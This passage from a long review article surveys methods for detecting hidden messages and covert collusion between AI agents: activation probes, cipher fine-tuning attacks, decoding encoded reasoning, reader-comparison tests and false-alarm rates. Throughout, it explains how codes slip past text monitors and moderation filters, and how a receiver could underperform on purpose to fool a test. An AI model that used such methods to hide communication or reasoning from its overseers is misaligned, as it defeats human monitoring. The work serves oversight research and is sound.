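| Top two minus bottom two | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Classifier on score summaries | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on all activations | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Similarity between agents | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

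The averages for the new tasks don't show how much results on individual tasks changed between the two versions. The result for the classifier on score summaries fell from 0.86 to 0.48 on a software deployment task and rose from 0.66 to 0.99 on code review. Each kind of task has at most six collusion runs and six control runs, so a few runs can change the result greatly.

Results also depend on the model. Detection scores for Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on the new tasks, depending on the method. Scores for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 on the three kinds of task where it produced usable collusion runs. In the blackjack game, scores for gpt-oss-20b ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 depending on the method, and an overseer wouldn't know in advance which method to trust.

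Rose and colleagues acknowledge that AUROC is a poor measure of performance when false alarms have to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, their best method caught only 38 per cent of Llama's collusion runs on the new tasks. The 1 per cent rate is only nominal, because a single false alarm among the 36 control runs is already 2.8 per cent.

Detection is harder in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents instead of four, the highest-score method fell from 0.84 to 0.51 on the new tasks. When there are more honest agents, one of them is more likely to get a high score by accident.

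### Hidden signals at the blackjack table

In the blackjack game, the model is instructed to do the encoding itself, and the sampler is ordinary. One colluder, the Counter, learns whether the remaining cards favour the players and has to pass this on in casual table talk. The other, the Big Player, interprets the remark and bets accordingly. Each pair invents its own code in private. In one game, the Counter asked a question if the count was negative, made a plain statement if it was neutral and said something enthusiastic if it was high. Each of the 20 games has a collusion run and a control run.

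The probe transferred well to this game, even though the training committees used no codes. Tests of text monitors by Rose and colleagues suggest that the table talk alone can also be a reliable signal, although they argue that it isn't. Qwen3-32B, reading the conversation, flagged only one of the 20 collusion runs. But Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, identified all 20 with no false alarms after seeing a description of the threat and sample games that used other codes. When its examples came from the committees, which is a fairer comparison with the probe, it caught 11 of 20, again with no false alarms. The hidden signals had therefore changed the text enough for a capable monitor to notice. The experiment shows that a probe can outperform a weak text monitor, but it doesn't test what happens when hidden signals leave no statistical trace in the text.

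It is also doubtful that the probe detected the signalling. If a code works, the Big Player's bets should rise with the count. The correlation between bets and count averaged 0.42, but it ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 and was below 0.5 in nine of the games. Rose and colleagues kept those games because the agents were still trying to use their code. The probe still separated collusion runs from control runs almost perfectly, as it would if it detected the colluders' role rather than successful communication.

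The perfect score for similarity between agents may reflect only a difference in the players' instructions. In the control runs, all four players have the same kind of instructions. In the collusion runs, two have quite different ones, which remain in their context while the researchers record the activations. This difference would also help explain why the method fails on the new tasks, where even honest agents often have different roles. It isn't a full explanation, because the method also did badly on stock recommendations, where the honest agents' roles are alike.

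The timing of the measurement raises another doubt. To keep the comparison fair, Rose and colleagues used activations from the final phase, when every player gets the same user prompt. During the game, the Counter is told the count before each hand. If the final prompt doesn't include the count, the Counter may have had nothing to encode at that point.

The April version also reports preliminary evidence on decoding, finding that the receiving agent's activations diverge from those of honest players at the words that carry the signal. The honest players see the same words, so the text itself can't explain the difference. But the Big Player is told to watch the Counter's messages, so the difference might come from closer attention to that speaker. A better comparison would be a player with a harmless reason to follow the same messages, such as having to answer any questions in them.

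### Collusion without an instruction

For the last column of the table, Rose and colleagues used an environment by Xinrui Shi and colleagues (2026) in which two agents review each other's work. A fault limits the length of their messages, so neither can send enough for a proper check. They sometimes approve the work anyway. The researchers labeled 229 of 480 rounds as having at least one colluding agent. Three of the five methods performed at chance, and the best reached 0.73.

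Even this modest result is hard to interpret, because only two of the 229 rounds contained any stated reasoning about collusion, and Rose and colleagues say the agents may simply have judged badly. The agents also weren't hiding messages from anyone, so the experiment doesn't test a probe on encoding that agents do without being told to.

A second experiment imitated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents could find a request for help on a message board and post a solution there. In 1,152 runs with gpt-oss-120b, only four agents did so. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four positive examples are too few to support a conclusion. The probe also came from Qwen3-32B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers, and the researchers cut these to the 2,880 that gpt-oss-120b uses. Because the two networks were trained separately,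 there is no reason to expect the same position to represent the same thing in both. Rose and colleagues call the test exploratory.

### Models trained on a cipher

When a company lets customers fine-tune its model, a customer can teach the model a cipher and then use it to exchange harmful requests and answers that ordinary filters don't detect. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) tested whether the company could detect this from the fine-tuned model's activations.

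They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B on various ciphers and other copies on ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about proteins. They then trained one linear probe on activations from several of these models, taken at the last token of the input in layer 32. The positive examples from the cipher-trained models were harmful requests written in the cipher. The table gives the percentage of such requests that each method detected, including a trusted Claude model that saw only the text and the fine-tuned model's judgement of its own input:

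| Cipher | Used to train the probe? | Probe | Trusted model | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character codes (ASCII) | yes | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Letter substitution, two keys | yes | 100 | 100 | 99.7 to 99.8 |
| First word of each line of verse | yes | 100 | 45.8 | 87.4 |
| Letter substitution, new key | no | 96.8 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Last word of each line of verse | no | 99.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 |
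| Letters as grid coordinates | no | 99.5 | 100 | 99.7 |

The probe was right 99.6 to 100 per cent of the time on the ordinary tasks. OpenAI's moderation filter, which isn't designed for ciphers, detected almost none of the coded requests.

The probe did better than the other methods only on the two verse codes, but its lead there was clear, even on the code it wasn't trained on. Text in the other ciphers looks like gibberish or a list of numbers, so a model can flag it as suspicious from the text alone, without access to activations. Verse is a better test of steganography because the lines read like harmless poetry.

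However, the probe might have learned to recognise the format. Both verse codes use short lines of poetry, so a probe that learned to flag such verse from one code would also flag the other. Youstra and colleagues chose not to define what harmless use of a cipher-trained model would look like, so the benchmark contains no harmless requests in cipher. A probe that flagged every strange-looking prompt could therefore have achieved the same detection rates.

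Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text detected few harmful requests in unfamiliar ciphers, but adding a single family of ciphers to its training data greatly improved its performance. They conclude that the model represents harm in a way that doesn't depend on the cipher. However, all the coded text in the benchmark was harmful, so the improvement could also have come from the probe learning to classify any coded text as harmful.

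They also found that the signal was spread over many directions. After they removed the probe's direction, they could train another probe on what was left, and it worked almost as well for the first hundred repetitions. They take this as evidence that the network represents harm in many dimensions. Pushing the activations along these directions sometimes weakened the model's refusals, which supports their interpretation. But if the two groups of prompts differ in format, vocabulary and length as well as harmfulness, a probe would find many separating directions for that reason alone.

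*Trojan-Speak* (2026) gave the same coded text to models that had learned the cipher and models that hadn't. Probes trained only on plain text detected harmful content with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 in the models that could decode the text and 0.27 to 0.46 in those that couldn't. Since the text was the same, its odd appearance can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that decoding makes the meaning detectable in the activations. However, the probes detected harmful content rather than decoding itself, so they should not flag a harmless message in the same cipher.

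Some of the low figures are below chance, although *Trojan-Speak* describes them as chance. A score of 0.27 means that the probe usually ranked harmless text above harmful text, so reversing its output would give 0.73. Some feature of the coded text, perhaps its length, probably affected the probe even in models that couldn't understand the text.

Youstra and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. They also left out a subtler method, described by Xander Davies and colleagues (2025), in which the model refuses a multiple-choice question but indicates the answer by which of two ordinary refusals it gives. Neither the request nor the reply has to look encoded, so a probe that depended on odd text would have little to detect.

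### Recovering reasoning written in a cipher

If a model reasons in a code, an overseer would like to read the reasoning as well as detect the code. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, to write its chain of thought in ROT-13 and its answers in English. ROT-13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "California" becomes "Pnyvsbeavn". The fine-tuned model, which has the encoding in its weights, is the positive case. Their method needs only this model and its activations, not labelled examples or the original model.

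The 50 test questions required two steps of reasoning. One asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. Its encoded reasoning named the right person 73.5 per cent of the time and the right state 83.7 per cent.

Fang and Marks used the logit lens to read the reasoning. It converts an earlier layer's hidden state into token scores as if it came from the final layer. These scores roughly indicate which words the layer's activations represent. While the model was spelling out a word in ROT-13, the scores from intermediate layers were often higher for the English word. The match was best around layer 58.

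They took the most likely word at each position and removed repeats, which are common because one word in ROT-13 can take several tokens. A small Llama model then turned the list into readable English, and a larger one graded how closely this text matched the true reasoning. Layer 58 gave much better transcripts than layer 40, and keeping only the words with high scores improved the transcripts further.

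Fang and Marks describe the recovery as substantial, but a grade from another model doesn't measure what proportion of the words was recovered. The rewriting step also makes it hard to know what the activations contributed, because a language model given a list with "astronaut", "woman" and "born" could add Sally Ride from general knowledge. Comparing the names and facts in the list with those in the final paragraph would show how much the rewriting added.

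ROT-13 is an easy target because an overseer can see that the text is encoded, and anyone who recognises the cipher can translate it without looking inside the model. Each encoded word also corresponds to one English word, which the logit lens can find near the place where the model writes the encoded word. In the bucket code from the first section, by contrast, the visible word "attaching" stands for the bits 01. The logit lens would probably show "attaching" or another word that fits the sentence, because the hidden bits aren't a word in the vocabulary. A longer hidden message might be spread over a whole paragraph, with no single position where its meaning appears.

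The way Fang and Marks trained the model may also have helped. They translated the original model's reasoning into ROT-13, then trained the model to reproduce the translated text using small, low-rank changes to its weights. The easiest way for the model to do this may have been to keep reasoning in English and translate in its later layers. They warn that a code that arose through reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for results, might be more complex and correspond less closely to English.

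### Controls for an intent probe

To find out what a probe has learned, a researcher can test it on cases that separate encoding from the things that usually accompany it. The table shows which cases a probe would flag if it responded only to the feature at the top of each column:

| Test case | An instruction to encode | Secrecy as a topic | Odd-looking text | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A player has a secret code and a count to send | yes | yes | no | yes |
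| The same player has no count to send | yes | yes | no | no |
| A user asks for a birthday message with a name hidden in it | yes | no | no | yes |
| A user asks how card counters signal to each other | no | yes | no | no |
| A user asks the model to copy random letters | no | no | yes | no |
| A model trained to signal does so without being told | no | no | no | yes |

The top row resembles the blackjack experiment, and three of the four explanations predict the same result there. Adding the second row would allow a comparison of the same prompt with and without encoding. The birthday message shows whether the probe detects harmless encoding or only secretive behaviour. The question about card counters tests whether discussing codes is enough to trigger the probe.

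Rose and colleagues took some steps against these confounds. They varied the names, fields and style of the instructions, and gave some honest agents aggressive personalities so that the probe couldn't just learn to flag forceful language. They also kept the instruction to collude out of the user prompt where they recorded activations. But it was still in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of an agent's context, so the network still processed it.

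In a further check, a probe trained to separate two random halves of the honest agents performed at chance. This makes an accidental fault in the data less likely, but none of those agents was told to collude, so the check can't show whether the main probe responds to such an instruction.

The collusion runs that Rose and colleagues discarded might show whether the probe detects collusion or only the instruction to collude. In the revised version, they excluded 14 of the 50 committee runs because the two colluders had not both voted for their target or had shown no sign of coordination. These agents had received the instruction but had not fully carried it out. If they scored as highly as successful colluders, the probe would probably be detecting the instruction. Another test would be to run a colluder's messages through the model again without the secret instructions. Any remaining signal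 would have to come from the conversation, where a text monitor might also find it.

The bottom row of the table matters most for a model that has learned to hide messages without anyone asking it to. None of these four studies tested a probe on such a model. The nearest experiment on uninstructed behaviour involved agents approving work they couldn't check, and the cipher experiments used models that people had deliberately trained. Models that developed a code while training against a monitor, as in the experiments Anwar and colleagues cite, would be a better test because the probe would have no instruction to detect. Labelling the examples would be harder, since a researcher would first have to show that the text carried a message, for instance by its effect on a reader.

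## Inferring a hidden message from its effect on a reader

Nobody has a trusted sample of clean text to compare a model's chain of thought with, so an overseer may have to look for signs of hidden messages in the reader's behaviour. Anwar and colleagues note that researchers have often resorted to asking another language model whether the reasoning looks illegible or suspicious. That model can miss encoded reasoning that reads normally, and it can flag strange wording that is a harmless by-product of training. In February 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed comparing the suspected receiver's behaviour with that of a trusted reader who lacks the key, which requires no sample of clean reasoning.

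### The steganographic gap

Suppose the guards leave one of two prison gates unlocked each night, and Alice knows which. She writes Bob a letter about the weather. Without the letter, Bob and a trusted prisoner of similar intelligence each pick the right gate half of the time. After both read it, Bob is right 95 per cent of the time and the other prisoner still 50 per cent. The gap between their improvements is 45 percentage points. With such a letter each night, Bob would pick the right gate about 19 times in 20 nights. Someone guessing would do that well in only about one of every 50,000 runs of 20 nights.

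Anwar and colleagues call Bob the Receiver and the trusted prisoner the Sentinel. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X$ the information that both readers have anyway, $Z$ the suspicious text and $u$ the score for an answer. If $\mathcal V$ is the set of strategies $d$ available to a reader, his best average score without the text is

$$U_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\sup_{d\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[u(Y,d[X])\bigr]$$

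His score with the text, $U_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,Z)$, has the same form. The usable information in the text is the improvement, and the steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' improvements:

$$I_{\mathcal V}=U_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,Z)-U_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),\qquad \Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}}$$

Subtracting the score without the text matters because Bob may already know the prison better. If he found the right gate 80 per cent of the time without the letter, the letter would add only 15 points. Dividing $\Delta$ by $I_{\text{rec}}$ gives a normalised gap, which is 1 if the text helps only the Receiver and 0 if it helps both equally. If the other prisoner had reached 65 per cent with the letter, the normalised gap would be $30/45\approx0.67$.

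Usable information depends on how hard a text is to read, which Shannon's information ignores. An encrypted letter contains the plan, but only a reader with the key can use it. The gap also depends on how useful the payload is rather than how long it is, so a thousand bits of old football results produce no gap even though one bit about the gate produces a large one.

### Why the test can work on statistically perfect text

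Let $s$ be 0 if the east gate is open and 1 if the west gate is. Alice and Bob share a random bit $k$, which they use once. Alice uses a distribution-preserving scheme to hide $s$ in her letter if $k$ is 0, or the opposite bit if $k$ is 1. To anyone without $k$, the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever gate is open, so the letter has the same distribution as ordinary text and reveals nothing about the gate. Bob's choices look ordinary too, since he goes east half the time and west the other half.

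The evidence for a hidden message is that Bob's choices match the open gate when he has read the letter and stop matching it when he hasn't. A warden who only watches would find no relationship between the letter and Bob's choice, because the random key removes it. The warden has to know which gate is open, or run the test again with a different letter.

Anwar and colleagues also work out the gap when the readers' task is to say whether a text contains a payload. If the Receiver can always tell, the normalised gap is $1-V$, where $V$ is the total variation distance between clean and stego text. The gap is then 1 for an exact scheme and 0 for a scheme that anyone could spot. A small gap on this task therefore doesn't show that a text has no payload. They suggest starting with statistical tests that need little compute and keeping the comparison of readers for closer investigation.

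### Experiments with a stand-in for the Receiver

Current models are not very good at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues had to create readers with an advantage. In the simplest experiment, which involved no decoding, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning on mathematics and science questions. The Receiver saw the original, and the Sentinel saw a copy in which a program had put some of the words into ROT-13. With the same model in both roles, the normalised gap rose from 0 when every word was legible to 1 when every word was in code. This confirms that the measure responds as intended, but it is little evidence of how well the measure detects real steganography.

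The result also depended on how the numbers in the reasoning were written. ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged, so the Sentinel could find the answer from the digits alone. When the researchers did not first spell the digits out as words, the gap never exceeded 0.15.

A second experiment used a learned code. Anwar and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model to track a coin through a series of flips, with a penalty for writing "heads" or "tails". One copy wrote "Sun" and "Moon" instead. Another could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The encoding was in the weights and the prompt, and each model acted as the Receiver of its own reasoning. With a copy that reasoned in plain words as the Sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.70 for the two-word code and 0.92 for the four-word code. When the copy that used only "Sun" and "Moon" read the four-word code, the gap was 0.29.

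The reasoning raised the Receiver's accuracy on the four-word code by 52 points, so its accuracy without the reasoning was at most 48 per cent. The question had two possible answers, and always giving the more common one would have scored at least 50 per cent. The definition requires the best possible score, which prompting had therefore failed to bring out. The error is small here, but underestimating the Sentinel in the same way can create a gap where there is no code. Giving the Sentinel more time to think reduced the gap, and it worked out the code more often.

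The third experiment came closer to a realistic threat. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on between 2,000 and 6,000 examples of reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model then had to write a program with a backdoor triggered by a secret input, and the readers had to find that input in its reasoning. The gap grew with the amount of training. It was larger with GPT-5 as the Sentinel than with GPT-4.1, although GPT-5 is more advanced. Anwar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may share tendencies with its fine-tuned copy, or that newer models have stricter guardrails. If GPT-5 was refusing to look for a backdoor, those refusals account for part of the gap.

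They also tested a code that anyone could read. A model wrote summaries of loan applications, with a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and nationality alone decided the loans. Both the trained model and its untrained base predicted about 88 per cent of the decisions from the summaries, so there was no positive gap. But the summaries did not help either model identify the applicant's nationality. Since nationality determined the decision, a model given the rule could have identified the nationality as often as it predicted the decision. The zero gap on nationality therefore shows that the models failed to use information the summaries contained.

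### Six planted codes and the trouble with paraphrasing

In a larger test on loan summaries, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B to encode nationality in six different ways and to decode it. Nationality again determined the decision, and the decoder was right every time. The Sentinel had trained only on ordinary summaries, on which it scored 68 per cent. The table gives the Receiver's lead over the Sentinel in percentage points, and the Receiver's accuracy in per cent after another model had paraphrased the summaries:

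| What carries the nationality | Lead | After mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 52 | 100 | 61 |
| Numbered list or dashes | 34 | 96 | 74 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 28 | 84 | 38 |
| Active or passive voice | 27 | 50 | 52 |
| Neutral summary or one with invented risks | 48 | 100 | 95 |
| Same facts put favourably or unfavourably | 28 | 100 | 100 |

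The test found all six codes, but the 52-point gap for headings is too high. Those summaries were longer and more hesitant than those familiar to the Sentinel, so it approved nearly everyone. When the Sentinel rewrote each summary in its own style before judging it, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent, which cuts the gap to about 35 points. About a third of the original gap was therefore due to the unfamiliar style. A useful control would be uncoded summaries in an equally unfamiliar style.

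The last two columns are relevant to a test that Anthropic has used to look for encoded reasoning. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, researchers paraphrase a trained model's reasoning, then fine-tune one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the second copy does worse, the original wording may have contained something useful that the paraphrase removed. Anwar and colleagues' mild paraphraser, whose prompt they adapted from Anthropic's, left five of the six codes largely readable, so equal performance wouldn't rule out a code. The aggressive one changed the meaning of 16 per cent of the summaries that a model checked, in one case turning annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones. Worse performance could therefore come from such errors. Anwar and colleagues planted these codes in loan summaries, and mathematical reasoning may offer fewer ways to hide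 information.

### Comparing a partner with an outsider

The steganographic gap requires the auditor to choose a task that the hidden information helps with. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, avoids this choice by observing the suspected partner in its normal work. The test rewords a message while keeping its meaning and checks whether the partner acts differently. It then repeats the check with an outsider in the partner's place. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions or notes. The auditor needs the logged prompts and the ability to rerun the model, but not the activations that a probe would use.

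The size of a reader's reaction is the total variation distance between its actions before and after the rewording. If the partner lowers its price 80 per cent of the time after the original message and 30 per cent of the time after the paraphrase, and otherwise keeps it the same, the distance is 0.5. If the outsider's figures are 10 and 15 per cent, its distance is 0.05 and the score is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. Denamganaï also subtracts the difference between two batches of replies to the unchanged message, so that a reader whose replies vary at random doesn't appear to be following a code.

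The experiment used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all played by a DeepSeek model. A private instruction told one seller to keep its price if a colleague's message began with S and to lower it if the message began with L. A script wrote the colleague's messages, so the encoding took place outside any model. Each condition had ten markets. The last two columns show how many of them Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged for collusion from the messages alone:

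| Condition | Score (95% interval) | Flagged from the speaker's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 | 9 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 | 10 |
| Shared bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 | 10 |
| Letter code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 | 6 |
| Letter code, words agree with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 | 9 |
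| Letter code, words contradict it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 | 9 |

The last two rows come from the same ten markets. The most informative comparison is between the shared bonus with neutral messages and the letter code, because the speaker's messages came from the same script in both. They began with S or L at random whether or not anyone was using the letter, so no test on those messages could distinguish the two conditions better than chance. The partner's behaviour still separated them clearly. This is direct evidence that a reader's reaction can reveal a code that leaves the distribution of the text unchanged, though the experiment relied on a scripted speaker and an obedient partner.

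The scores pool 40 replayed turns from ten markets, so they don't give a false-positive rate for a single market. Judging by the width of the intervals, a score from one market with four replayed turns would have a standard error between 0.1 and 0.3, so an overseer would want to replay more than four turns. The test also misses collusion through a shared bonus, where the sellers need no code.

The test can only detect codes that depend on wording. If Alice signals by choosing whether to mention the weather or the food, a faithful paraphrase keeps her choice and the partner reacts as before. The test would probably miss codes like the favourable and unfavourable loan summaries for the same reason. Replaying only the partner's model could also miss a message that a separate program decodes, because the program's original output would still be in the logged prompt. The overseer would have to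 rerun the program on the paraphrase as well.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

On a shared marketplace, the operator usually can't rerun another company's agents. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for this situation that uses only the visible messages, tool calls and timing. It combines five signals:

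- how well an agent's messages predict the outcome, such as who wins a contract, over repeated runs
- whether the pattern of outcomes disappears when the analyst shuffles the agents' identities
- differences in word frequencies from ordinary messages in that setting
- the timing of messages and actions
- the order and content of tool calls

A classifier turns these into one score. The analyst uses collusion-free runs to set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 or 0.1 per cent. The design also includes an opponent who knows how the detector works. After each round, the opponent tries new versions of the code, perhaps with different synonyms or delays, and keeps the one with the lowest score that still delivers enough bits.

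Nobody has reported measurements from this design yet. Ghanem labels every figure in the results tables an illustrative placeholder, so the detector's real error rates and its performance against a changing code are unknown.

The theoretical part does not depend on those figures. It applies Pinsker's inequality to whole traces instead of single texts. For example, if clean and colluding traces diverge by 0.005 nats, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can catch at most 6 per cent of colluding runs. Ghanem argues that agents can stay under such a limit only by sending few bits, because a larger payload generally increases the divergence. That isn't true of text on its own, since range coding uses practically all of a model's entropy with no divergence. Colluders who use an exact scheme like this are more likely to reveal themselves through their actions than through their text,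 because the traces can also include their bids.

The detector relies mainly on the link between messages and outcomes. This works against a fixed code, such as S for "hold", but fails if the agents use a fresh key for each message, as Alice and Bob did with the gates. The operator might still notice that two suppliers' bids move together, but suppliers with the same costs can bid that way without communicating.

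Honest messages also predict outcomes. For example, a supplier who complains of low stock will probably bid high. The analyst therefore needs examples of normal behaviour to set the threshold. In a simulation, these are easy to get by running agents that have no reason to collude. On a real marketplace, the analyst would have to know which past runs were free of collusion. The same difficulty led Anwar and colleagues to abandon a reference distribution for reasoning.

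### Missed messages and innocent gaps

An auditor can test a reader only with access to it. The auditor can replay a chain of thought to the model that wrote it, in a setting where a dangerous action does no harm, but can't test the attacker in *TrojanStego*, who reads the leaked key in a published report. The reader must also respond during the test. If an agent stores a hidden instruction and acts on it a month later, a test that ends before then will show no gap.

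Even if the reader cooperates fully, a test can miss a hidden message by leaving out the information needed to use it. Suppose Alice's letter tells Bob to go east if the guard is wearing a hat and west if he isn't. If the test doesn't mention the guard, Bob does no better than chance and the gap is zero, but on the night of the escape he sees the guard and picks the right gate. Anwar and colleagues prove that omitting such a detail can hide a payload completely, and that for any finite list of test questions, there is a payload that helps with none of them. Adding questions can reduce the number of undetected payloads but not eliminate them, so they recommend a set of tasks based on specific threats.

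A Receiver who recognises the test can also do badly on purpose. Bob, for example, could pick a gate at random. Doing badly without being noticed is harder when the text also contains useful open information, because a model that gained nothing from its own reasoning would look odd. To avoid this, the Receiver would have to do about as well as the Sentinel, whose ability it may not know.

False alarms arise when the Receiver has an advantage over the Sentinel that doesn't come from a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which a noisy measurement, with no message in it, lets a capable Receiver answer correctly 69 per cent of the time while a weak Sentinel stays at 50 per cent. They attribute the false alarm to a badly chosen Sentinel and suggest trying several, including stronger ones.

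A stronger Sentinel won't help if the Receiver's advantage is experience shared with the sender. For example, a manager might write "handle this like Leeds" to a colleague who worked on the Leeds contract. The colleague might choose the right option 95 per cent of the time and an equally able stranger 50 per cent, the same gap as with Alice's letter. A model's notes to itself could work similarly if they relied on abbreviations it had picked up in training.

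The auditor could give the stranger the history of the Leeds contract and see whether the gap closes. Paraphrasing would also help, because the colleague should react the same way to any wording that still mentions Leeds. But if the writer and the colleague had a private abbreviation for the Leeds approach, a paraphrase might remove it and change the colleague's behaviour, just as it would with a secret code. Denamganaï leaves such harmless shorthand to future work.

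## Rarity, false alarms and detectors in a working pipeline

The share of alarms that are correct depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of outputs that contain hidden messages. Researchers usually test detectors on similar numbers of clean and stego texts, but someone monitoring ordinary traffic may have to find a handful of hidden messages among millions of innocent outputs.

### How often an alarm is right

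Suppose that one output in 10,000 hides a message, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of those outputs and 1 per cent of the clean ones. Among a million outputs, 100 hide a message, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean outputs. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or about 0.9 per cent. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of outputs with a message, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate,

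$$\Pr(\text{message}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

An alarm has some value, since it raises the probability of a message from 0.01 to 0.9 per cent. But a reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to check them all.

Catching more of the messages barely helps, because a detector that caught all 100 would still be right in only 1 per cent of its alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent instead would raise that figure to 47 per cent. To show that the rate is that low, the overseer would need about 30,000 clean texts without a single alarm, because a detector that raises no alarms on $n$ clean texts could still plausibly have a true false-positive rate as high as $3/n$. Rose and colleagues, by comparison, had 36 control runs for their new tasks.

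The overseer could also run a second test on the flagged outputs. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent errors, it would keep 81 of the messages and about 100 of the false alarms, so 45 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right. The resource-intensive comparison of two readers might suit this stage. However, if both tests respond to the same unusual prose style, the second will mostly repeat the first one's false alarms.

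### Hiding a message on request

The figure of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often deployed models hide messages. To test how well models can do it when told to, Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, gave 34 models an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, and a list of evenly spaced numbers. Each model had to answer in sentences whose first letters encoded the digits, using a table that matched digits to letters. The model itself does the encoding, and the sampler is ordinary.

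Most models did badly. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 92 per cent of the numbers right when the list had four digits in all, 79 per cent with eight digits, 29 per cent with 16 and 12 per cent with 50. It encoded every eight-digit list correctly when each number was a single digit, but at most three rising lists of eight evenly spaced single digits exist (0 to 7, 1 to 8 and 2 to 9), so identifying one takes fewer than two bits. The result shows that the model can control the first letters of eight sentences, but it doesn't show that the model can send an arbitrary eight-digit number.

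The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read only the question and the answer, and caught about one in a hundred of Opus 4.5's single-digit messages. Counting the sentences that begin with one of the ten letters in the table might have done better. By Karpov's estimate, those letters begin 55 to 60 per cent of English words. If they begin sentences about as often, eight sentences in a row will all start with one of them in only 1 or 2 per cent of clean texts. A warden who knew the letters could therefore catch every correctly encoded message of that length, but if messages were rare, most of the texts he flagged would be clean.

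Later models in a family tended to do better. Average accuracy rose from 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 55 per cent for Opus 4.5. But some newer models refused more often, which makes their ability harder to judge. In six of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 declined the instruction and then partly carried it out.

Karpov also tested whether five models could hide the working for a problem in the text of an innocent-looking answer. He chose arithmetic, equations and mazes that each model nearly always solved with visible working and usually failed without it. A trial counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered at once and when it first wrote 400 full stops, which controlled for the extra computation that additional tokens allow. The success rate was zero in most of the 18 combinations of model and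 task, and at most 11 per cent in the rest.

The full stops usually helped more than the hidden working. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 128 problems only with the full stops and on none only with the hidden working. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 14 and 11. The comparison somewhat favours the full stops, because a solution after full stops only had to be correct, while one with hidden working also had to escape the monitor. The code also held only one letter per sentence, so a model could store very little of its working.

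### Why reasoning in secret is harder

Prompting may fail to bring out an ability that training would, so *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares prompting with two kinds of training. The paper tests three skills. In hidden messaging, the model hides a given list of values in its answer to an unrelated question. In openly encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in an illegible code without disguising it. In hidden reasoning, it works through the problem inside an answer that appears to be about something else.

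For example, a switch that starts at 0 and is given the instructions flip, keep, flip and flip goes through the states 1, 1, 0 and 1. A model could record each 1 by putting a word in bold and each 0 by leaving a word plain. In hidden messaging, the prompt lists the four states, so the model looks up the third state to format the third word. In hidden reasoning, the model has to read the second state from the bold second word, apply the third instruction, leave the third word plain and choose a word that continues the visible answer. In openly encoded reasoning, it does the same calculation but has no visible answer to write.

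Schulz and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from having to do all of this in a single pass through the network. Their experiments were not designed to test this, but the pattern of errors fits it. When they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a five-step version of this task, it learned openly encoded reasoning almost at once and hidden messaging in about 100 training steps. After 760 steps of training on hidden reasoning, it got only 69 per cent of the states right, where guessing would get 50. It got the first state right, but its accuracy was close to chance from the third onwards. The model was apparently computing the first few states internally and writing them down, but not using what it had written to compute the rest.

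Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies correct examples, worked better. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to encode 95 per cent of the values correctly. The two tasks were to track the remainder of a running total after division by three and to follow a ball under five cups.

| Model | Running total: hidden messaging | Running total: hidden reasoning | Cups: hidden messaging | Cups: hidden reasoning |
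|---|---|---|---|---|
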